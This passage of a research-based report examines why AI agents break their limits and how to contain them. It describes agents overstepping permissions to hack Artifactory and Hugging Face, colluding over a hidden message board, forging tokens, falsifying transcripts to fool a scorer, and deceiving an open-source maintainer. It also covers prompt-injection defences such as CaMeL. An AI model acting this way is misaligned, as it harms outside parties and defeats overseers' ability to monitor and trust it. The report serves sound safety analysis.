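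Compaction most increased violations of rules specific to one organisation. These rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as destroying a live database. A firm's £5,000 payment limit is an organisation-specific rule. Chen also found that the model writing the summary mattered more than the model acting on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's.

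In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) carried out 1,200 simulated runs with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and separately varied whether the limits were still in the context and whether the agent had any means of breaking them.

| | Forbidden action possible | Forbidden action impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the context | 9% of runs broke a limit | 0% |
| Limits removed | 55% | 0% |

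The design explains the zeros but not the difference between 9% and 55%. In ten further kinds of work, including customer refunds and purchasing, agents broke a limit in 62% of runs when the limits were missing and in none when the researchers restored them. In four of those kinds of work, compaction led to violations only when the summary left out the limits, in which case agents broke one in 87% of runs. Ying and colleagues removed the limits deliberately, so these figures measure how often agents break limits after losing them, not how often they lose them.

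### Pressure and conflicting values

An agent can also drift from a limit it can still read. Arike and colleagues sent their share-trading agents news of more successful rivals and emails from unhappy stakeholders, none of which told the agents to change their goal. Over 30 simulated quarters with a plainly stated goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to maximise profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. Messages that appealed to the agents' helpfulness, such as descriptions of a pension fund's losses, worked better than blunt demands.

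Newer models resist this kind of pressure well. In the same simulation, Menon and colleagues found almost no drift over 30 steps in models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only the older GPT-4o mini drifted.

Coding agents did worse in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026). Each agent worked through 12 programming tasks ten times under one rule, with arguments against that rule in the code comments. When the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule in none of the runs at first and in all of them by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, its violation rate hardly changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 also broke rules that conflicted with privacy or security more readily than rules that protected them, whereas Grok Code Fast 1 broke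 rules that protected privacy.

These comments are close to prompt injection, and an attacker who could edit the code could write the same ones. But honest text can also create pressure. If a supplier truthfully writes that a late payment will lead to job losses, the email may push the invoice assistant to pay before the bookkeeper has checked the bill, even though the supplier is not attacking it.

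Urgency seems to matter less than missing limits. In Ying and colleagues' runs where the limits were removed and a forbidden action was available, time pressure or a similar strain raised violations from 49% to 61%. Violations rose by 27 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna but fell slightly for MiniMax-M2.7.

### Copying what came before

A language model tends to continue patterns in its context, including those in its own earlier actions. Arike and colleagues tested this by telling share-trading agents to pursue profit and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, but sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. Across the models, failing to undo earlier choices was generally a larger problem than making wrong new ones.

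To test whether the long delay caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with equally long filler, a single repeated token, and drift was much lower. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of random replies. These results point to the agent imitating its earlier replies, more than to the delay, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

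An agent can pick up another agent's drift in the same way. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps, then gave its history to newer models, each of which ran for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. When the history contained a 32-step change of goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

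The effect was weaker in a second simulation, where agents had to sort an emergency-room queue to put insured patients first. Most models recovered there, possibly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. A firm that replaces its invoice assistant's model mid-job should still be wary of giving the new model the old transcript.

### Persistence when the task is blocked

In tests by Ying and colleagues, agents broke a limit in 28 of 300 runs where the limits were still in the context and a forbidden action was available. The breakdown by task and model implies that all 28 came from one task, recovering a research file, in which the approved routes run out and the agent can reach an outside service it has no permission to use. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7 used the service in every run where it was available, and GPT-5.6 Luna used it in 18 of 20. The other two models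 never used it while they could read the limits.

So loss of instructions can't explain every case. The agent at PocketOS behaved similarly when it met an obstacle and searched for a stronger token, and impossible tasks were also a factor in the OpenAI evaluation of July 2026. But agents can exceed their instructions without meeting an obstacle. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes tests at the UK AI Security Institute in which some agents did so even though they could have completed the task as intended.

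### Reward-seeking learned in training

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards instead of what the user or developer wants. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell from behaviour alone which aim the model has learned.

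Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two:

1. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a grader that rewards finishing tasks and company leaders who value honesty.
2. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed.
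3. They gave both copies coding tasks in which the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing the job.
4. They subtracted one rate of broken promises from the other. If *R* is that rate,

gap = *R*(grader wants completion, leaders want honesty) − *R*(grader wants honesty, leaders want completion)

A large positive gap means that the model's behaviour favours the grader. During the training run behind OpenAI's o3, the gap grew from 16 points (40% − 24%) at an early stage to 78 points (87% − 9%) at a late one. In a separate test on coding style, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

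The o3 versions had received no safety training, so these rates may not hold for released models. Reward-seeking is also not necessarily drift in the strict sense, since a model could have the tendency from the first step of a run. It could still look like drift to the bookkeeper, because an assistant trained to value completed tasks may respect the payment limit for weeks, then split a payment when it can't clear an invoice any other way.

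### Changed goals, unclear instructions or unrealistic tests

Researchers disagree about how to interpret these experiments. Some results look like a change of goal. When Arike and colleagues asked agents at the end of a run what they were trying to achieve, the models that had drifted most named the wrong goal most often. Saebo and colleagues had a second model look for deliberate violations. By the ninth task, it found in every run that GPT-5 mini was openly planning to break its rule.

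Other results suggest that the agent lacked information about what its user wanted. Arike and colleagues nearly eliminated drift under pressure by stating that profit was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore emissions. In Menon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 mini followed its goal consistently only after they spelled out that the budget included shares the model already held. In tests without pressure, Saebo and colleagues also recorded violations that their second model did not classify as deliberate, which suggests that the agent just failed to follow the rule. Ying and colleagues had deprived their agents of their limits, so those agents hardly abandoned them.

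The tests may also be too artificial. Arike and colleagues doubt that real agents will face such simple choices between two goals or such persistent pressure, and Saebo and colleagues call their own rules somewhat contrived. Models also sometimes notice that they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues found GPT-5.5 treating a conflict between user and grader as a test and writing the code the user preferred. A test can therefore understate a problem as well as exaggerate it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that evaluations may produce behaviour that never occurs in real use, so researchers need evidence from outside the laboratory.

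Missing or unclear limits explain more of the measured drift in current models than changed goals do, since restoring the limits often removes the drift. The main exceptions are reward-seeking and the blocked research task. The tests are artificial, which is a good reason to distrust the percentages, but the incident with Yue's inbox happened outside a test.

### Incidents outside the experiments

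METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for overreach, such as breaking out of a sandbox or using resources the agent was not meant to have, and for deception, such as lying to the user. Twenty-five cases involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

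The collection shows that such behaviour happens but not how often, because METR doesn't know how many runs the 44 cases came from and chose them for being interesting or well described. METR picked 18 of them from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating in its own evaluations. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. That difference probably reflects what each company publishes more than whose models behave worse. METR believes most of these 24 cases happened in real use. Companies shared the last two anonymously.

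Worse cases may also have gone unreported or unnoticed. METR collected the incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and let companies withdraw silently and redact information about themselves.

The short public descriptions also don't usually show which mechanism caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to rerun the models involved, read the full transcripts and search the training data for runs that rewarded similar behaviour. That could take weeks or months for each incident.

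### What reduces drift

The best-tested remedy is to keep the limits out of the summary and add them back word for word after every compaction. In Chen's experiment, this took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0% for all seven models. Rules in the system message, which many harnesses never compact, didn't decay. Shah and Kathrotia cite a harness that replaced old tool results with placeholders and solved as many programming problems as it did by summarising them, at lower cost. They infer that rewriting a conversation loses limits but merely shortening it need not. The invoice assistant's payment limit should therefore be in its standing instructions, not in a message the bookkeeper typed on Monday.

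The blocked research task shows that some models break limits they can still read, so the harness also needs to check the payment limit. To catch split payments, it should add up all payments the assistant has prepared for the same supplier or invoice.

Shorter runs should help too, since they involve fewer summaries and less past behaviour to copy. Arike and colleagues found more drift after agents had spent longer pursuing another goal, and Menon and colleagues found more after 32 steps than after 16. Neither study tested whether splitting one long job into several short ones keeps an agent on task. If the firm does split the work, it should start each session with the original instructions and the current ledger, but not the previous session's conversation.

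An agent also needs an acceptable way to stop without finishing. The assistant could have a tool that marks an invoice as blocked, gives the reason and passes it to the bookkeeper. Evidence for this is thin, because none of these experiments compared agents with and without such a tool. Ying and colleagues counted reporting a block as a safe outcome, but three of their five models still used the forbidden service. The behavior rewarded in training may matter more than the tool. The late version of o3 broke its promise in only 9% of runs when it believed the grader valued honesty, so developers may need to reward truthful reports of failure before agents reliably make them.

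## Two incidents of July 2026 and how people responded

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Later that month, agents in a similar test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to slip malicious code into public software. No attacker directed the agents in either case. Both organisations could have stopped their tests at any time, but staff did so only after the agents had been acting on outside systems for days.

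### A hacking test with a shared credential

OpenAI's test used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access and turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, was also involved.

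The agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. Many sandboxes used the same Artifactory credential, which allowed each agent to leave files that the others could read. In May, agents in training runs began using these files as a message board, starting with a request for a file that one agent needed for its task. The credential permitted this, so it took no hacking. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run found a flaw in Artifactory that let them use the shared credential to gain administrator access.

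### Tasks that no model had solved

In OpenAI's evaluations, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Comparing the two groups per task gives

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them work.

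Some of the 198 tasks may be very difficult rather than impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified vulnerability. If that held for OpenAI's set, it would mean at least 269 such tasks, more than the 198, so either the estimate is too high or models reached some of the correct answers by other means.

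Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for workarounds, and training had sometimes rewarded them for finding one. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library it wasn't supposed to see. It broke into where the library was stored, copied the library and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

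### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice what was happening before the agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Became Artifactory administrators and scanned the research network | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the run need not stop |
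| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found the compromise and took the service offline |
| 6–7 July | | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
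| 19 July | Became Artifactory administrators again and reached other OpenAI systems | OpenAI received an alert and stopped the evaluation |
| 20 July | | The two companies realised they were investigating the same agents |

The advice on 27 June to let the ExploitGym run continue looks like the worst decision in hindsight. The responders had traced the scan to the run and knew that its agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network. They did not yet know that the agents had become administrators the day before. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice, but one likely reason is that a network scan looks normal during a hacking test.

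The agents sent Artifactory so much traffic that it failed late on 4 July. Staff noticed the compromise while they were restoring Artifactory, not by watching the agents. Without the outage, the agents might have kept their administrator access for longer.

OpenAI then fixed the flaws it knew about. It removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and rebuilt it, which erased the message board. It restarted the evaluations on 7 July, but shortly after midnight on 8 July agents reached the internet through Artifactory again. Later that day they built a new message board by writing messages as folder names. They could create folders because they needed the same permission to install packages.

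OpenAI points out that the research model had trained while the first message board existed. Rebuilding the service couldn't remove anything the model had learned from that. The managers in charge of incident response also didn't yet understand how significant the message board was. They treated the incident mainly as a fault in Artifactory, so they restarted similar agents on similar tasks.

### How the agents got into Hugging Face

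On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on the company's site. It confirmed that the tokens gave write access to the platform and posted them on the message board. The next day, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset, and Hugging Face's software revealed some of the company's production credentials while processing it. The agents also found a way to run commands on the servers that process datasets, and eventually did so on 41 of them.

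Some of the credentials on those servers opened other systems. Within 13 hours of running their first command, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, including a 731 MB file from a user's account.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the company's count of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, a period that includes the agents' preparations. They took 7,677 of those actions on 11 July alone, or more than five a minute. According to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Hugging Face thinks a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses, but not as quickly.

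### Hugging Face's detection and investigation

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security alerts. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this system exposed the intrusion by connecting several signals. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Most of the break-in happened over a weekend, so slow weekend alerting may have given the agents extra time, although the company doesn't say this.

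The investigators then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the events to commercial AI models, but the requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own servers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Using its own servers also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

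The investigators also had to work out which parts of the logs belonged to the real attack. SANS, a security training organisation, describes the logs as full of agents' monologues and benchmark code that looked like malware.

### How OpenAI discovered its own part

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's own investigation began two days later with an alert about a separate compromise inside the company.

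The earlier agents had made that second compromise possible. On 13 July, they stole the key that Artifactory uses to sign its tokens. They left a copy in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone on the research network could read, along with the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found this material and made themselves a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted as genuine.

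Cancelling the first agents' tokens would not have prevented this, because anyone with the signing key can make new ones. OpenAI had to replace the key, but it didn't yet know that anyone had stolen it.

The alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also took control of the server running Artifactory and created another administrator account, which staff deleted early the next morning.

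While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used. It contacted Hugging Face so that the company could replace them, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. The companies identified the source only by comparing their evidence.

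The agents had created 22 administrator accounts and used 311 Artifactory repositories for messages. OpenAI's responders removed the accounts and disabled the repositories. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all use and training of the research model.

### What the agents were trying to do

Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation, according to a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI agrees and says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks.

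Wijk and colleagues, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a stranger motive. Within hours of starting the new message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way.

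OpenAI had no such check. The agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, many attacked Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 were mainly trying to do this, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The researchers warn that these two motives were often hard to separate.

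### How they worked together

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 used the message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Most agents on the board followed the others. Of the 533 that had been there for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

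A few agents became coordinators and assigned work to the rest. Some ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it thinks they carried this habit over to the message board.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but their objections rarely changed what they did. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided not to participate because the activity was malicious. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access, but another agent vetoed the email as social engineering.

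Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The researchers don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs. The attack had therefore already slowed when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Whether any agent considered telling a person

Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered reporting the hacking or cheating to a human. They found three to six, none of which tried to do so. Some treated reporting as outside their task, and some saw no way to reach anyone. Others reported problems to the message board instead, as if the other agents were in charge.

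Giving agents a clear way to contact a person would address one of these reasons. It might not be enough, since the agents that saw no way to report didn't look for one, and nobody has tested whether these models would use such a channel.

### Transcripts that the agents falsified

The agents also developed ways to make their transcripts show commands or results that differed from the real ones. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. Every case they found was a small test, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. Many agents also tried to erase earlier entries, apparently without success.

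OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Yet the transcripts it gave the researchers contained falsified results. These statements could both be true if the logs are separate from the transcripts, but it isn't clear from either report whether they are.

Falsified transcripts are another reason to check the invoice assistant's transcript against the bank's own log, which the assistant can't alter.

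### Limits of the outside investigation

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the second compromise, OpenAI's response or how training had produced the behaviour. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free model credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

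The researchers also couldn't run the research model themselves. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though it was one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and the researchers can't rule out that it misled them deliberately. Their counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than their findings about motives, which depended more on the model's interpretation.

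### OpenAI's new rules for alerts

OpenAI now has other models monitor the reasoning and actions of agents during training and evaluation, and aims to extend this to all use of models with tools. The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.

OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. In August, OpenAI was working on software to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers a page.

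A new incident plan will specify who can pause a run, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart. Restart approval matters because the evaluations resumed on 7 July before OpenAI understood what the agents had been doing.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so catching the same behaviour again is an easier test than catching something new. An earlier page also helps only if people act on it, and in June people received an alert and let the run continue.

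### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of two hacking challenges with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

AISI had given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape from a sandbox as OpenAI's agents did. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change. Scientific American reports that AISI considers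 this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to.

The maintainer could inspect the code and reject it before it took effect. Hugging Face's servers processed the malicious dataset automatically, so nobody there could review it first. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it warns that in several cases the agents failed only because people were alert, and that no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

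The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

AISI responded much faster than OpenAI had in June, but it had taken about three days to notice the problem. Its general network monitoring raised the alert only because the agent used Tor, and AISI had no system for checking the agents' actions in real time. It is now adding one and tightening limits on internet access.

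The causes partly resemble those at OpenAI. Some of AISI's instructions were misconfigured and led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within its limits. But agents also acted this way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering, because it wasn't clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction.

One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. As with the signing key at OpenAI, stopping one run would not have removed the messages and accounts it had left for the next.

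### What this implies for ordinary use

These tests differed from ordinary use in ways that made hacking more likely. The agents were assigned to hack, and both organisations had turned off the classifiers that would normally block it. Most of the activity at OpenAI came from an unreleased model, and some agents had much larger reasoning budgets than customers can buy. AISI is unsure when its agents understood that they were affecting real people. A firm therefore can't use the share of runs that went wrong to estimate how often its own agents will misbehave.

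OpenAI argues that its normal safeguards would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, its production harness and instructions cut the tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also tested auto-review, in which a second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions and either blocks them or asks the user. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

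The argument is reasonable, but the evidence comes from OpenAI's own early tests. Wijk and colleagues think the hacking classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though they did not test this. A classifier that flags most actions still lets some through, and these agents were persistent and shared every success. If auto-review passes a decision to the user, the result depends on whether the user understands the request well enough to refuse it.

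Safeguards against hacking would also do little for a firm whose agent misbehaves in an ordinary way. If the invoice assistant splits a payment to get around its limit, a reviewing model given that limit might catch it, but a classifier that looks for cyberattacks is not designed to.

Other causes of the two incidents don't depend on hacking. Many firms have credentials that several programs share, accidentally published tokens, and tasks that an agent can't complete as instructed. They may also have alerts that staff can dismiss without checking what the agent has done.

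The incidents are most relevant to organisations that run powerful models without the usual safeguards, such as AI developers and the institutes that test their models. AISI also sees the danger in capable agents that exceed their task during internal research or when they have privileged access. Customers' safeguards don't protect anyone from those agents, and Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its test.

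## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do: separation, data-flow rules and sandboxes

Even the most resistant models sometimes follow injected text, so a firm has to work out what the surrounding software can still guarantee when this happens. OpenAI similarly advises businesses that permission checks and policies must keep working when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

### Permissions that are dangerous in combination

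An attacker can easily steal private data from an agent that can read it, takes in content the attacker may have written, and can communicate with the outside world. Willison (June 2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Removing any one of the three permissions stops the theft.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such a flaw, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors usually fixed the flaw by blocking the route that let data out, which left the model as easy to fool as before. A firm that combines tools from several suppliers can't count on a similar fix, because each supplier controls only its own tool.

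The trifecta describes data theft, but invoice fraud can succeed without any private data leaving the firm. Removing the invoice assistant's ability to send mail would make the firm's ledger safer, but the assistant could still prepare a payment to the attacker's account.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) covers both cases because it widens the third permission to include changing anything. Within one session, an agent should be able to do no more than two of these things: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run on its own and needs a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

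The invoice assistant has all three properties, so the firm would have to give one up:

| What the firm gives up | What the assistant can still do alone | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Process mail from an approved list of senders | Handle an invoice from a new supplier |
| Sensitive systems and private data | Acknowledge an invoice that other software forwards to it | Check the invoice against the ledger or prepare a payment |
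| Changes and outside communication | Read invoices, compare them with the ledger, draft replies | Send a reply, edit the supplier list or create a payment |

A list of approved senders would not have stopped the attacker who wrote from a real supplier's mailbox. The assistant can't do its job without the ledger and the bank. The last row is closest to the existing setup, since the bank already holds payments until they are released, but the bookkeeper would also have to approve every reply and every edit to the supplier list. Meta concedes that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

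Splitting the work between two sessions would not satisfy the rule. One session could read the mail and write a list of payments, and a second could start with a clean context and prepare those payments. But the list would include the attacker's account number, so the second session would also be processing untrustworthy input. To apply the rule properly, the firm needs software that tracks where each value came from.

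### Planning without reading the email

In the ordinary agent loop, the model that chooses the tool calls also reads their results. A harness can keep the results from the model by storing each one in a named variable and giving the model only the name. Suppose a user asks an agent to forward the three newest emails to a colleague. The model outputs a call to fetch them, receives the name "emails_1", and outputs a call to send "emails_1" to the colleague. The harness fills in the text when it sends the message. An injection in the emails can't change which tool the model calls or which recipient it chooses, because the model never receives the injected text.

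Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested such a planner with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. No attacks succeeded against it, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent. But without attacks, the planner completed only about 46% of the benchmark's 97 tasks, compared with 82% for the ordinary agent. A planner like this can't find the amount due on an invoice, for example, although it can forward the invoice.

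Willison had proposed a way around this in April 2023, called the dual-LLM pattern. It uses a planner model, which has the tools but never receives untrusted text, and a reader model, which processes that text but has no tools. The planner can call the reader to extract the amount due, and the harness stores the answer in a variable that the planner passes on without receiving its value.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) compared this separation with training the model to resist injections. The test agent ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, and the attacks tried to make it include a secret in a call to an outside service. They still succeeded 32.5% of the time against SecAlign, a defence based on such training. Splitting the agent into a planner and a reader stopped the leak, because the reader never had access to the secret.

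A simpler pattern removes text from the context once the agent has used it. Willison describes a car dealer's chatbot that turns a customer's question into a database query, then deletes the question before writing the reply, so a hidden demand for a discount can't influence it. This would do little against the fraudulent invoice, because the assistant extracts and keeps the false account number.

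The dual-LLM pattern has the same weakness. Researchers at Google DeepMind give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in some meeting notes. An injection in the notes can make the reader model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The planner still follows the steps the user wanted, but it sends the document to the attacker.

### How CaMeL handles the fraudulent bank details

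Debenedetti and colleagues at DeepMind built CaMeL in 2025 to fix this weakness. CaMeL turns the plan into a program and tracks where each value in it came from. Willison (2025) explains the method in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using a request to email a reminder as the example. The method would work similarly for invoices.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay the invoice in message 212. The planner, which receives the request but not the message, writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python:

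```
message = read_email(212)
details = ask_reader("Find the amount and account number", message)
create_payment(account=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, executes the program:

1. The interpreter opens the message and stores it with a label recording that it came from an outside sender.
2. It gives the text to the reader. The attacker's paragraph fools the reader completely, and the reader returns the attacker's account number. The paragraph also asks for a change to the supplier list, but the reader has no tools and the program contains no such step.
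3. The interpreter stores the reader's answer with the same label as the message, because the answer derives from it.
4. Before it creates the payment, the interpreter runs the firm's policy, a short function that receives the name of the tool, the values and their labels. This firm accepts account numbers only from the bookkeeper or from a supplier list that a person has checked.
5. The label shows that this account number came from an email, so the policy blocks the payment. The firm could also have the interpreter ask the bookkeeper.

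The policy would also block a genuine change of bank details. It doesn't depend on how convincing the paragraph is, so an attacker can't make the attack more likely to succeed by rewriting the paragraph.

The planner might instead have written a program that takes the account number from the supplier list. The payment would then go to the real supplier, unless an earlier session had saved the attacker's number in the list. If that number had been saved without its label, CaMeL would treat it as trusted. The firm therefore needs a rule for edits to the supplier list as well as for payments.

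The amount is harder to protect. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rule that forbids any transfer whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. Under that rule, the invoice assistant could never pay an invoice by itself, because the supplier always determines the amount. The firm could accept an amount from an email if it matches an order in the ledger or is below a limit, but an attacker could then choose any amount that meets either condition.

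CaMeL can also improve privacy. Extracting an account number is easier than writing the plan, so a firm could run a small model as the reader on its own computer. The provider of the planner's model would then never receive the suppliers' emails.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. It completed 49 of the 97 tasks, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks. Some failures came from poor plans, which would probably be less common with a stronger model, and others came from policies that blocked legitimate work. Debenedetti and colleagues, quoted by Willison, say that CaMeL effectively solves AgentDojo but that prompt injection is not fully solved.

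CaMeL checks each tool call when the program reaches it. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole program before any tool runs, so it can enforce rules about order, such as requiring a person to confirm a supplier's new account before any payment to it. In a test based on a security team's work, CaMeLoT rejected all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the test shows what the extension adds but doesn't measure CaMeL's general reliability.

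### FIDES and its successor

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues introduced in their 2025 paper, gives each piece of data two labels. One states whether the data is trusted. The other lists who may read it. If the agent derives a new value *z* from *x* and *y*, then

trusted(*z*) = trusted(*x*) and trusted(*y*)

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

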